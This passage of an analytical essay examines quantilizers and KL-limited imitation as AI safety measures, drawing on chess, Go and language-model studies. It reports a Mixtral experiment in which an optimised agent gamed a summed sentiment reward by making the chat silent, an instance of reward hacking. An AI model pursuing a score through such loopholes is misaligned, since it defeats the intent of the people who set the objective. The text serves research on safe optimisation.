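Cohen and colleagues tested parts of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model that was close to the state of the art in 2024. They simulated a chat between a teacher and a student. Mixtral, without any chat training, wrote the student's lines and also served as the imitator of the teacher. The agent wrote the teacher's lines and had to stay close to that imitator. Another model rated the sentiment of each student reply from 0 to 1, and the agent's reward was the sum of these ratings over a chat of 256 tokens (word pieces).

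Each chat had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats, enforced by the design of the agent's network. The researchers had also tried the more common method, a constant penalty per token, but it failed. Either the agent found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty no longer mattered, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never learned anything. They ran the experiment three times with 20 nats and four times with 10, and discarded one 10-nat run because its agent earned much less reward than the others.

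The agents learned to say nothing. An empty student reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and silent turns use so few tokens that many fit into one chat. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it in the first few turns to establish the silence. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing used very little of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which let it fit in even more turns. With 10 nats, the budget was too small for the new spacing, and the agent stayed silent only part of the time.

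GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of chats and rated Mixtral's teacher better than the 20-nat agent in 88.7% of cases and better than the 10-nat agent in 84.7%. It also rated Mixtral's chats more complex and less predictable, in 96% and 71% of cases. When Cohen and colleagues retrained the agents on chats twice as long with the same limit on total divergence, empty replies were about as frequent as before at 10 nats and more frequent at 20. The limit per token had halved, but a single divergence at the start was still enough to cause a lasting change. For this reason, they advise developers to watch the total divergence.

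The silence may have been the imitator's mistake, or the human text behind Mixtral might have continued the same way. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 such conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If so, the agent was within 10 nats of Mixtral but further than that from the people. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody counted such conversations. Web text also contains blank forms and broken transcripts, so after several empty turns it may well continue with another.

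The experiment is better evidence that simple behaviour departs little from the imitator than that high-scoring actions tend to lie where the imitator is inaccurate. Silence scored well because the reward was summed over however many turns fit into the chat. If the reward had been the average rating per reply, silence would have scored 0.5, and a friendly teacher could probably have scored higher. With that small change, the same imitator might have produced a livelier teacher. The theorem also requires an unprecedented situation, but the chats began with a teacher talking to a student, which is familiar to a model trained on much of the web.

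### Whether high-scoring plans are simple

The link between the imitator's errors and utility rests on one premise, that plans with nearly the highest score have short descriptions. Cohen and colleagues say they did not verify it. Silence was probably close to optimal, but that isn't why it is simple. Without the premise, it still follows that an open-minded imitator makes errors in new situations and that these errors favour simple behaviour. But most simple behaviours, such as repeating one word or copying out the customer's letter, would score terribly at a help desk, and selection would discard them.

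Within the theory, the premise is easy to satisfy because "search for whatever scores highest" is a short instruction if the score has a short description, as a sum of rewards does. But the shop's formula might be a network with a million parameters. If nothing in the correspondence helps to reconstruct it, K(U) could be millions of bits, and the theorem would still be true but would guarantee almost nothing.

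Program length also ignores running time. A few pages of code could describe perfect chess by giving the rules and an exhaustive search, but no computer could finish the search. A neural imitator does a limited amount of computation for each word, so it can't contain a twin that has to run such a search. It may contain something weaker, because a network that has learned to imitate people who plan has some planning ability of its own, and redirecting that ability toward a different goal might take only a small change. I put more weight on that possibility than on the theorem's exhaustive search, but the proof doesn't cover it.

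### Whether a score reaches further than an example

In an online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that if a situation is familiar enough for past rewards to predict future ones, then past behaviour is probably also a good guide to what normal behaviour would be. The reader saw no reason to think that the limits of imitation are more fundamental than those of learning from reward. Another reader replied that reward generalises further, because a person could sensibly reward an agent for winning at chess, arriving safely or curing malaria, even if the agent took steps that the person would not.

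The reply seems right for goals that people can check at the end. The first time a shed lands in a pond, the shop still wants a satisfied customer at a reasonable cost, although nobody knows yet what a clerk would write. But this makes the safety problem worse, because the score would keep steering the choice in situations where the imitator gives little indication of what is normal. If the objector is right, the score becomes meaningless at about the same point as the imitator, and selecting by it is closer to drawing at random from the imitator's guesses.

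Ebtekar and Cohen's model gives the objector some support where an agent has to learn what brings reward, because predictions of reward also become ambiguous in novel situations. But a quantilizer's score is usually a fixed formula. It produces a number for the shed letter just as it does for the scratched table, so the quantilizer can keep ranking actions whether or not the scores still mean anything.

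### Ideal learners and trained networks

No real imitator keeps a list of all programs, and Cohen and colleagues concede that Solomonoff induction is unrealistic. But they regard it as an extreme form of careful, open-minded reasoning, and they think that if it fails, people should be wary of systems that become more like it. They also cite the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, who argues that neural networks generalise well because they approximate a preference for short programs.

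Researchers disagree about how good the approximation is. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that the standard practice of keeping a network's weights small amounts to a very strong preference for algorithmic simplicity. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) is sceptical that the ideal explains much about deep networks. Kolmogorov complexity isn't computable, so any predictor that someone can run has to use some other, computable measure of description length. Under a network's own measure, the extra instruction "until the first shed letter" might be far longer or far shorter than it is in a programming language.

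The theorem also needs a learner that keeps every longer alternative, weighted by its probability, as well as one that prefers simplicity. The twin is longer than the program it copies, so a learner that kept only the simplest explanation of the clerks would have no reason to choose the twin. The imitator gives the twins' plans some probability only because it retains the longer alternatives. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), Cohen and colleagues propose a remedy, an imitator that asks for help when its leading hypotheses disagree, which also depends on retaining these weighted alternatives.

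A trained network is a single function. Training rewards it for spreading probability sensibly over the kinds of letters in the archive, but the archive doesn't test how it does so for replies about sheds. It might spread probability over several possible replies, as the ideal learner does, or it might put most of the probability on wrong ones. Then the theorem's guaranteed minimum for score-seeking plans would no longer apply, and the size of the imitator's errors would depend on what the network learned.

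## The contingent view: when the best actions are the easiest to predict

The furniture shop gets far more letters about scratched tables than about sheds in ponds. If the clerks have learned from thousands of these common letters which replies work, selecting for a high score favours replies near the middle of the data, where the imitator has the most examples.

### A demonstrator who tries to score well

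A common model of someone who aims at a score but doesn't always reach it gives each action a probability of

p(a) ∝ exp(β × U(a))

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and β measures how reliably the person prefers better actions to worse ones. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the best action takes over. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, notes that a large share of the algorithms that learn by trial and error also produce behaviour of this exponential form.

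Suppose an apology with a replacement scores 90 points, a partial refund 80 and a request for a photograph 60, and β is 0.1 per point. A reply is then about 2.7 times as likely as one that scores ten points lower, so the clerks send the apology 70.5% of the time, the refund 26% and the photograph request 3.5%.

Under this model the best single action is always the most common one, but it may still be rare. If N alternatives all trail the best action by Δ points, then

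p(best) = 1 / (1 + N × exp(−βΔ))

When βΔ = 3, the best action has a probability of 40% with 30 alternatives and about 1 in 50,000 with a million. A chess player chooses among a few dozen legal moves, while a clerk could write any letter, but a thousand wordings of the same apology are one action to the shop, so the effective number of alternatives is much smaller than the number of possible letters.

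### Selecting a move that people play 40% of the time

The Go professionals in Shin and colleagues' study chose the move the program ranked first about 40% of the time. If an accurate imitator gives the best move in a position a 40% probability, a quantilizer with α = 10% that ranks moves by a correct score will always play it, because that move alone fills the top 10% of the probability. The imitator's training data contains many examples of this choice.

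The quantilizer plays the best move every time, which makes that move 2.5 times as probable as it was under the imitator. The guarantee allows a factor of up to 10. The quantilizer's divergence from the imitator is ln 2.5, or 0.9 nats, compared with 2.3 nats if the selection had consisted of many small actions. Reducing α to 1%, or to one in a million, does not change its play. If the score is right, no mistake can score higher than the best move, so the enrichment factor for imitator mistakes is zero.

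A whole game played like this would be far beyond what people achieve, as with the plan of 100 top-1% decisions. But every step would be familiar, as long as the good steps don't lead into positions people never reach.

An average of 40% is also a poor guide to any single position. Players might find the best move 40% of the time in every position, or always find it in 40% of positions and never in the rest. In the first case the quantilizer always has a common best move to select, but in the second it has one in only 40% of positions.

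### How predictable good chess moves are

Chess is a good place to test this because players have left hundreds of millions of recorded games, and engines far stronger than any human can score every move. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes Maia, a set of nine imitators that predict a human's next move without looking ahead. Each learned from 12 million games on the website Lichess, all by players within a single 100-point band of skill ratings. The bands lie between 1100 and 1900, and the site's average rating is about 1500.

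On test sets of about 500,000 positions per band, the Maia networks matched 51% to 53% of the human moves at their best. Stockfish, a leading engine that plays to win, matched 33% to 41%, and Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, matched at most 46%.

The researchers then used Stockfish to estimate how much each human move reduced the player's chance of winning. Maia's accuracy tended to be higher for better moves. It also rose with the gap between the best and second-best moves. The researchers' explanation is that the only good move is often obvious, such as recapturing a piece. The formula for p(best) also predicts the effect of the gap, since a larger Δ makes the best action more common.

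Later imitators show the same pattern. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a single network trained on 169 million games, with both players' ratings as inputs. It predicted 53.3% of moves, averaged over three skill groups, against 51.4% for the best single Maia network. It too was less accurate on worse moves, because people try to avoid them and bad choices are more random than good ones. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents Maia-3, which predicted 57.1% of moves on a test set where Maia-2 predicted 52.0%, with a larger improvement for stronger players. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) reports that Maia-3's accuracy rose from 52% for players rated 900 to 1200 to 61% for those rated 2500 to 2800, then fell to 58% above 2800.

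This is good evidence that strong moves are common in chess, but weaker evidence that the imitator is accurate about them. If people play the best move in a position 40% of the time and six other moves 10% each, an imitator that assigns exactly those probabilities will always have the best move as its top prediction. Its top-move accuracy is therefore 100% when people play that move and 0% when they play any other, even though its probabilities are equally accurate for all seven. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) makes the related criticism that top-move accuracy doesn't capture the natural variability of human choices.

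*Otter* (2026) presents an imitator that takes the clock and the course of the game into account. Its error analysis reports that the imitator systematically underpredicts blunders, and attributes this to the small weight of rare events in training. That can only be part of the explanation. The standard training objective is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true frequencies, so a well-trained imitator would give a blunder that players make 2% of the time a probability of 2%, and still never make it the top prediction.

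*Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) measures how well the imitator plays overall. When players were very short of time, an imitator without clock data played better than they did by 0.149 pawns per move, while one with clock data was off by only 0.014. The first imitator overestimates how often players choose good moves, so its errors are at the top of the ranking, as the structural view predicts. But people readily play these moves when they have time to think, and a quantilizer that selects them does no harm.

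### Strong moves that people miss

The exponential model treats human error as noise around the best action, but players also have blind spots. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) collects more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at its lowest skill setting and the best move at higher ones. There, its top prediction was the best move only 14% of the time for players rated below 1200, but 89% of the time for those rated 1800 to 1999. In the exponential model, no value of β above zero makes a blunder the most common choice. The researchers picked the positions for this property, so the percentages don't measure how often such blind spots occur.

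The network's internal state encoded the threats on the board. Simple classifiers could read 172 chess concepts from it with about 96% accuracy at every skill setting. Retraining only the network's last layer to output the best move raised the figure for the weakest players from 14% to 83%. The imitator's bad moves in these positions are therefore accurate copies of human errors more than failures of its own.

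Strong players also miss good moves, as with move 37. Zaidi and Guerzhoy (2024), in *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess*, trained a classifier to recognise the moves that players call brilliant. Among moves that a strong engine rates equally, the classifier is more likely to label a move brilliant if a weaker engine rates it lower. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) similarly measures how counter-intuitive a solution is by how much a move's probability rises from AlphaZero's initial estimate to the end of its search. Both measures pick out moves that are good for reasons a quick look doesn't reveal. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, adds that non-experts struggle to follow an engine's best line when it offers several viable alternatives at each step. This happens especially in nearly balanced positions, which make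 up about two thirds of the total.

An imitator may miss only a few good moves, but those moves can decide the game. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) paired a Maia network with a slightly weaker Leela network trained without human games. Against the same opponent, Maia alone scored 0.40 points per game and Leela 0.35. A selector that simulated the rest of the game after each network's suggested move scored 0.80. It usually followed Maia and switched to Leela at a few important moments. The selector had access to the opponent's replies in advance, which inflates the result, but Leela evidently suggested valuable moves that the imitator did not.

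The table shows how often a quantilizer plays a best move that people tend to overlook, assuming the imitator's probability for that move is correct. The chance is q/α, capped at 100%.

| Probability under the imitator | Chance at α = 10% | Chance at α = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 50% | 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

In chess, when the quantilizer misses the best move, it plays one of the next best instead, so its blind spots limit how strong it can be but don't make it dangerous.

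### Imitators that outplay their teachers

An imitator can play better than the people it learned from without choosing rare moves. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) starts with a noisy expert who plays a random move with probability ρ and the best move otherwise. If ρ is 60% and there are 30 legal moves, the expert plays the best one 42% of the time (40% deliberately and 2% by luck) and each of the others 2% of the time. A perfect imitator that samples from these probabilities plays exactly as well as the expert.

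Lowering the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the imitator favours its likeliest outputs, changes this. Near zero, the imitator always plays its likeliest move, which here is the best one. This also works when the imitator learns from a group of specialists. If one expert in five knows the right move and the other four guess among 30, the right move gets 23% of the probability and each wrong one gets 2.7%. Low temperature then acts as a majority vote, which picks the right move because the wrong guesses are scattered. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, in their setting, the imitator can't beat its best teacher without a change of this kind to the sampling.

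They tested this with language models that learned chess from the text of Lichess games, each with a cap on the players' ratings. At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500, but the model with a cap of 1500 did not surpass the players it learned from. The researchers suspect this is because stronger players' choices vary less, and they did find less variety in the games with the higher cap. They say, roughly, that a 1000-rated player resembles a noisy 1500-rated player, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a noisy 2000-rated one.

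For the model with the 1000 cap, low temperature raised the average estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per move, but by more than five in some positions. It raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23% to 30%, so the model's most probable move was still usually not the best one. The model improved by avoiding occasional blunders, and the exponential model describes such weak players poorly.

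Choosing the most likely output means using the imitator's own probability as the score. Any mistake that is individually rare drops out, and the enrichment factor goes to zero. The shop could do this with its drafts and get a program that avoids occasional mistakes but never suggests the stick of wax. Zhang and colleagues likewise caution that removing errors is no evidence that their models can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

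According to *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the vote works only if the teachers' errors are uncorrelated and the questions are of kinds that appear in the training data. In the paper's experiment, simulated experts, each with an independent set of false beliefs, wrote about a fictional world. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, a model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at zero temperature.

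The result depends on the experts holding different false beliefs. If 30% of them had shared one false answer and 20% had known the truth, low temperature would have produced the false answer every time. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that people often share misconceptions about subjects outside their own field. A model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know, so that experts supply most of the text on each subject. For unfamiliar questions, the model has to combine facts that no single teacher knew all of, and a vote among teachers doesn't help with that.

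### Imitating only the successes

Developers often improve a system by collecting its attempts, keeping the ones that succeeded and training it to imitate those. Russo asks how far this moves behaviour. By Bayes' theorem, if training works perfectly,

new probability = old probability × (success rate of the action / overall success rate)

Suppose two replies are equally common, and one satisfies 75% of customers and the other 25%. The overall success rate is 50%, so the first reply becomes 1.5 times as common and the second half as common. The new success rate is 62.5%, a relative improvement of 25%.

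Russo proves that this relative improvement, counted one choice at a time, always equals each of two other quantities. The first is the change in behaviour, measured by the chi-squared divergence, which is the average squared distance of the new-to-old probability ratio from 1. In the example, the ratios are 1.5 and 0.5, so the divergence is 0.25. The second is the action-influence, which measures how much success rates vary between actions, relative to their average. When the choice of action has little effect on success, the procedure therefore changes behaviour very little and brings little improvement. With success rates of 49.5% and 50.5%, it raises overall success from 50% to only 50.005%.

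The chi-squared divergence also restricts rare actions much more tightly than the KL divergence. If people take an action once in 10,000 times, a limit of 1 on the chi-squared divergence allows its probability to rise to about 1%, while a KL limit of 1 nat allows about 16%.

This supports the contingent view where success is common. If half of all replies satisfy the customer, no reply can become more than twice as common as before, however well it works. But this limit depends on how success is defined. If the shop counts only replies scoring in the top 1% as successes, the formula multiplies the probability of each such reply by 100 and drops all the others. This is a quantilizer with α = 1%, and its chi-squared divergence is 99.

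Russo's example of a strict threshold involves 100 slot machines. One reliably pays about 0.9, and the other 99 pay 0.5 on average but often pay close to nothing or close to 1. A moderately high threshold selects the reliable machine. A very high threshold favours the volatile machines, because they occasionally pay more than the reliable one ever does, and the average payout falls below its starting level. This failure comes from luck and would occur even if the imitator made no errors. A network that learns from the successes can add errors, and a stricter threshold leaves it fewer examples to learn from.

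### Costs that the score omits

As in Go, the score in chess leaves out almost nothing that the players want, whereas the help desk's formula ignores what a reply costs the shop. If C(a) is the cost that the score omits, in points, then a clerk who takes it into account behaves according to

p(a) ∝ exp(β × [U(a) − C(a)])

Comparing two replies a and b and solving for the difference in hidden cost gives

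C(a) − C(b) = U(a) − U(b) + (1/β) × ln[p(b)/p(a)]

Suppose the apology scores 90, the full refund with a free chair scores 100, and clerks send the refund 10,000 times less often. With β at 0.1, the refund's hidden cost is 10 + 92 = 102 points higher than the apology's. Among equally rare replies, the one with the highest score has the highest hidden cost. So although purposeful clerks make the best action common when the score is complete, they make rare, high-scoring actions suspicious when the score is incomplete. But the formula assumes that clerks have considered every reply, so it would assign an enormous, nonexistent cost to the stick of wax, which nobody has thought of.

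The rules of chess also limit what an imitator can get wrong. A program that picks from a list of legal moves can't make an illegal one. But Zhang and colleagues' models wrote moves as text and could produce illegal ones, and a model lost the game if it failed to write a legal move in five tries. A score that counted only captured pieces would give the highest score to a rook that jumped over its own pawns to take the queen. The promise of free furniture for life is the same kind of mistake, but the help desk has no equivalent set of rules for rejecting it.

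### Above the level of most players

Games are also scarce at the highest ratings. Maia-2 puts everyone rated above 2000 in one group. According to Carlson, Maia-3 learned from equal amounts of data for each 100-point band up to 2600, but from only one band's worth for all players above that. When Carlson raised the rating setting to 3200 in one middlegame position, the probability of the top move dropped from 65% to 27%, a change that little data supports.

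Carlson built a program that adjusts Maia-3's probabilities using an engine's search. It improved the average log-probability of the moves players actually made by 0.5% for players rated 2500 to 2600 and by 22% for those above 3000. A smaller version with extra games by strong players but no engine gained only about 0.5% at any level above 2800, so more data of the same kind was not enough. The engine helped most where the move Maia-3 rated most likely was a tactical error and the player played the engine's move instead. Players rated above 3000 avoided such errors 83% of the time.

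So the imitator does become less accurate where people play best, as the structural view predicts, and it assigns too much probability to moves that these players would reject. Yet the best moves remain common. In Carlson's sample of players above 2800, people played the engine's first choice about 49% of the time. The move they played was among Maia-3's 16 most likely in 99.7% of cases, even above 3000. Because the moves that the imitator overestimates are tactical errors, an engine that scores the candidates puts them near the bottom, and a quantilizer discards them. The help desk would have the same protection only if its formula gave low scores to the replies that its best clerks would refuse to send.

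## Does rarity make the imitator inaccurate, and in which direction?

Chess players rated above 2800 are both the strongest and the rarest in Maia-3's training data, so its errors in predicting their moves could come from the quality of the moves or simply from the shortage of games. If scarcity alone causes such errors, the furniture shop can fix them by training its imitator on more letters, and the errors should be as common at the bottom of the ranking as at the top.

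### Counting letters

Suppose the clerks have left n letters, and about αn of them score in the top fraction α. An imitator with no other information can only learn how often clerks write such letters by counting them. Chance alone typically shifts this count by about √(αn), so the relative error is about 1/√(αn). The table shows this for 10,000 letters.

| Selected fraction α | Letters in the region | Typical relative error |
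|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 3% |
| 1% | 100 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 32% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 100% |

Harder selection reaches regions that the imitator has learned less well. But the calculation applies to any small region, whatever its scores, because the lowest-scoring 0.1% of letters also contains ten examples, as does any 0.1% slice from the middle.

The errors are also mild enough to be tolerable for a quantilizer if they were the only problem. They are overestimates about as often as underestimates, and an overestimate of 32% is a density ratio of 1.32, which weakens the shop's guarantee by about a third. With a million letters, the typical error at 0.1% would fall back to 3%.

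### Replies that occur only once

The ten letters in the top 0.1% might all make the same offer, or each might make a different one. If the offers differ, the imitator may learn roughly how often clerks write such letters but very little about what the letters contain.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) analyzes arbitrary facts using the Good–Turing estimate, which can also estimate how much is missing from the archive. It estimates the chance that the next item will be of a new kind as the share of past items whose kind occurred exactly once. If 500 of the 10,000 letters make an offer that no other letter makes, about 5% of the clerks' future letters will make an offer that isn't in the archive.

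An imitator that only counted past offers would give those future offers no probability. It would overestimate the probability of the offers it had seen by about 5% on average, but it would produce no imitator mistakes because it would never make an offer that no clerk had made. It would also be useless for letters about anything new. A practical imitator has to move some probability to replies it has never seen, and the archive doesn't determine which ones. If it correctly moves 5% but gives half of that to offers no clerk would ever make, 2.5% of its drafts are mistakes.

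When data are sparse, the imitator has to generalise, which leads to mistakes. The shop can check whether this problem is worse at the top of the ranking by comparing the share of one-off offers among the 100 highest-scoring letters with the share in the whole archive. If the figures are 40% and 5%, the imitator has to generalise far more often where the quantilizer selects. If the top 100 are mostly plain apologies with a replacement, it has to generalise less often there. The shop should also check the bottom 100, since letters that went wrong probably did so in many different ways.

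### How selection magnifies a small error

A theorem about a related method shows how quickly the guarantees weaken. Instead of ranking an imitator's drafts, developers can train a model to predict each action from the situation and the total score that the demonstrator went on to get. They then ask the model for the actions that go with a high score. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, compare the trained model with an ideal one that has unlimited data. For a single decision, with scores between 0 and 1 and situations as common in use as in training, their bound becomes

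shortfall in score ≤ (1/α) × √(2L)

Here α is the share of demonstrations that achieve the requested score, and L is the model's average divergence from the true behaviour, in nats.

Suppose L is 0.00005, which makes the square root 0.01. If a tenth of demonstrations achieve the requested score, the shortfall is at most 0.1. If only one in a hundred does, the bound is 1, which is the whole range of the score, so it guarantees nothing. Restoring the bound of 0.1 would take a model with a hundredth of the divergence. In the version of the theorem that counts demonstrations, the error shrinks only with the fourth root of their number, so offsetting a tenfold smaller α takes 10,000 times as many demonstrations. These are upper bounds, and the real error may be much smaller.

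The bound is just as bad when the request is for very low scores, so it too is about coverage. The shortfall is in the score itself, so a model that falls short gives the shop worse replies by the shop's own formula. The theorem does not apply to hidden costs.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also point out that a learner can escape the problem if the set of models it chooses from is small and well structured, because it can then learn about high-scoring demonstrations from low-scoring ones. From a clerk's dull letters, an imitator can learn spelling, the shop's delivery times and how to address a customer, all of which an excellent letter needs. Simple counting doesn't account for this, so its estimate of a 32% error from ten letters may be far too high.

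This problem is harder to avoid with long plans. The paper includes a task of H steps in which demonstrators earn a reward above H/2 at most once in 10^(H/2) attempts. With 20 steps, that is at most once in ten billion. A method that learns only from complete attempts has almost no chance of getting a good example, while a method that learns the value of single steps needs only examples of each step. The same should hold for quantilizers, so one that ranks whole plans is likely to rely on much sparser data than one that ranks single replies.

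### Errors in a language with known probabilities

Bounds of this kind don't give the direction of the errors. Measuring it requires the true probability of each action, which nobody has for human text. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) therefore used an artificial language, the output of a GPT-2-type model they had trained on 1.5 million sentences from the web. Because this model can calculate the probability of any sentence it might write, p is known exactly. They then trained new models on a million of its sentences and tested them on 500,000 others. They measured error as the logarithm of the density ratio, log(q/p).

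The new models underestimated the probability of genuine sentences, and the error was worse for rarer sentences. After about five passes through the data, one model's estimates were almost exactly right for training sentences at every level of rarity, but still too low for test sentences. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the error, but it levelled off well short of zero.

Any imperfect imitator underestimates its teachers' sentences on average, because the average of log(q/p) over sentences from the true language equals −KL(p‖q), which is negative whenever q differs from p. The informative results are that the error grows with rarity and that more data didn't remove it.

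To find where the missing probability had gone, LeBrun and colleagues made up to 30 random edits to each test sentence, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing words. The models typically gave these damaged sentences too much probability, and gave too little to genuine sentences with the same tiny true probability. The researchers conclude that such models spread probability too evenly over all possible word sequences.

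These results partly support the third step, because the overestimates fall on things that the language's "speakers" would practically never produce. But they don't link those overestimates to high scores, and selection mostly discards mistakes such as garbled letters.

It is also unclear how often the models would write such sentences, because the researchers made them by editing rather than by sampling from the models. If a garbled sentence has a true probability of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ and the imitator gives it 1 in 10⁸⁰, the density ratio is enormous, but nobody will ever see that sentence. Only the combined probability of all such sentences matters for a quantilizer.

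A quantilizer selects from the imitator's drafts. Over these drafts, the average of log(q/p) is KL(q‖p), which is never negative, whereas over the clerks' own letters the average is never positive. Suppose the clerks send an apology 90% of the time and a refund 10%, while the imitator gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%. Most of the clerks' letters are apologies, which the imitator underestimates. Among the imitator's drafts, refunds are twice as common as they should be, and in the average this outweighs the slight shortage of apologies. So whatever the score, a quantilizer starts from a pool of drafts whose probabilities the imitator overestimates on average. The structural view also requires selection to increase this overestimation.

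### Models that predict what people say

The models in that experiment were small even for 2022. Newer work compares larger models with real people, but the true probabilities then have to be estimated by counting people's answers.

*On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) compared people's answers with the probabilities from Pythia language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. At least 100 people had typed the next word for each of 3,085 unfinished sentences, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a". When 75% of people gave the same word, the best model gave it a probability of only about 25%, a density ratio of a third. Larger models ranked people's answers better, but every size gave the answers too little probability. *Large-scale cloze evaluation* (2024) had already found that a small Pythia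 model ranked people's common answers too low and their rare ones too high. This resembles the flattening in the artificial language, but Pythia learned from general text and not from people completing these sentences, so some of the gap is probably a difference between writing text and completing sentences.

For rare answers, an imitator's probabilities may be closer to the truth than counts of human responses. If 0.3% of people would choose a word, there is a 74% chance that none of 100 people will mention it. An imitator that gave the word a probability of exactly 0.3% would then seem to overestimate it. Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, find that language models predict reading effort better than such counts do, partly because the counts are too coarse and partly because the models are accurate about infrequent words.

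When researchers ask a chat model to play a person, the error usually goes the other way, and the model does better than the person would. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, gave several models the reading tests that 2,359 Norwegian pupils had taken and told them to answer like a typical pupil aged 10 or 11. The pupils answered 69% of the questions correctly, while the models answered between 96% and 98.5% correctly. Within each model family tested, the stronger model was further from the pupils. Random guessing produced a more realistic spread of scores than any of the models. Limiting how much of a text the model could keep in memory made its answers more like the pupils'.

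Studies of adults find the same narrowing. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026), the most frequent answer to an analogy made up 64% of people's responses and 85% of the models'. The models' answers got better ratings overall because people also gave many uncommon, weak answers, but the models had no advantage when only the most frequent answers were compared. In *Beyond Averages* (2026), models recover which brands and promotions shoppers prefer but lose most of the variety in what they buy. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) reports that models gave fewer distinct answers than people across several surveys, and gave the same answer every time to some questions. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeats an inventory experiment with models, whose choices fell on a few values while people's spread over a wide range.

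These imitators overestimate the probability of the best-scoring answer, as the structural view predicts, but that answer is also common among humans. The density ratio for an answer that humans give with probability p can't exceed 1/p, so an imitator can overestimate an answer that 69% of pupils give by at most a factor of 1.46. These models underestimate the rare behaviour, which is mostly worse. A quantilizer built on one of them would have little in the tail to select, good or bad.

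That is only partly reassuring. A pupil could give any of the answers offered on a multiple-choice test, so the test can't reveal an imitator mistake in the strict sense. The models in these studies also worked from instructions, without training on the people they were imitating. *StudentSim* (2026) instead trains each simulator on a real learner's records.

### Rare moves and missing information

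*Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* studies imitators of that kind and comes close to what a quantilizer does. It sampled moves from imitators with and without clock data and scored them with Stockfish. When human players had less than 5% of their time left, they blundered on 11.6% of moves. The imitator with clock data blundered on 11.4%, and the one without on 9.5%.

The table puts these figures beside the earlier ones. The reading-test rows are for GPT-5.4.

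| Behaviour | People | Imitator | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word that most people choose to finish a sentence | 75% | about 25% | 0.33 |
| A correct answer on the reading test | 69% | 97% | 1.4 |
| A wrong answer on the reading test | 31% | 3% | 0.08 |
| A blunder in time trouble, imitator with a clock | 11.6% | 11.4% | 0.98 |
| A blunder in time trouble, imitator without a clock | 11.6% | 9.5% | 0.82 |

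The result with the clock suggests that rarity alone doesn't cause the underpredicted blunders that *Otter* attributes to it. Such desperate positions make up only about 3% of the test set, but if they are equally common among the 1.8 billion training positions, the imitator was trained on more than 50 million of them, which is still plenty of examples.

The imitator without a clock was trained on the same positions, but it had no information about how much time players had left, which explained their choices. It therefore learned an average of relaxed and hurried play, which was too strong when players were short of time and too weak when they had plenty. Both errors came from this averaging, and neither had much to do with rarity.

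Another comparison points the same way. The developers of Maia-3 discard everything that happens in a game after a player first drops below 30 seconds, as Monroe and colleagues explain. In the last 5% of a player's time, a large version of the imitator with a clock predicted 4.9 percentage points more of the moves than Maia-3 did. When the researchers fed it clock readings from unrelated positions, 4.3 points of this lead vanished. A model that had trained on many such positions was then hardly better than one that had trained on very few. (A false clock may mislead a model more than no clock would, so the test probably exaggerates somewhat.)

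An imitator may also be unable to do the calculation that people do. Carlson repeated the experiment in Go, adding a search program's evaluations to an imitator's predictions. The evaluations made almost no difference to predictions of amateurs' moves, but improved predictions of professionals' moves by about 2% in games from both 2014–15 and 2025. The Go imitator had learned from professional games, so a shortage of data explains less here than it does for Maia-3 above 3000. Carlson's explanation is that strong players check a few candidate moves by calculation, which an imitator that only recognises patterns can't reproduce.

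### An imitator that can't solve the puzzle

The forum post *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* gives an example in which the imitator lacks the ability altogether. A person and an AI can both solve Sudoku puzzles, but the AI can't solve them the way a person does. If the AI learns to imitate how the person fills in the grid, it will usually get the puzzle wrong. A quantilizer that samples from this imitation and scores the grids for correctness will usually fail too, unless α is very small.

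Suppose the person solves nine puzzles in ten and the imitator solves one in a million. The best-scoring action is then common among people, but the imitator underestimates its probability by a factor of 900,000. With α at 1%, the quantilizer succeeds at most once in 10,000 attempts. The error is large where the score is highest, as expected on the structural view, but it makes the quantilizer less useful but not less safe, because no action that people would avoid has become more likely.

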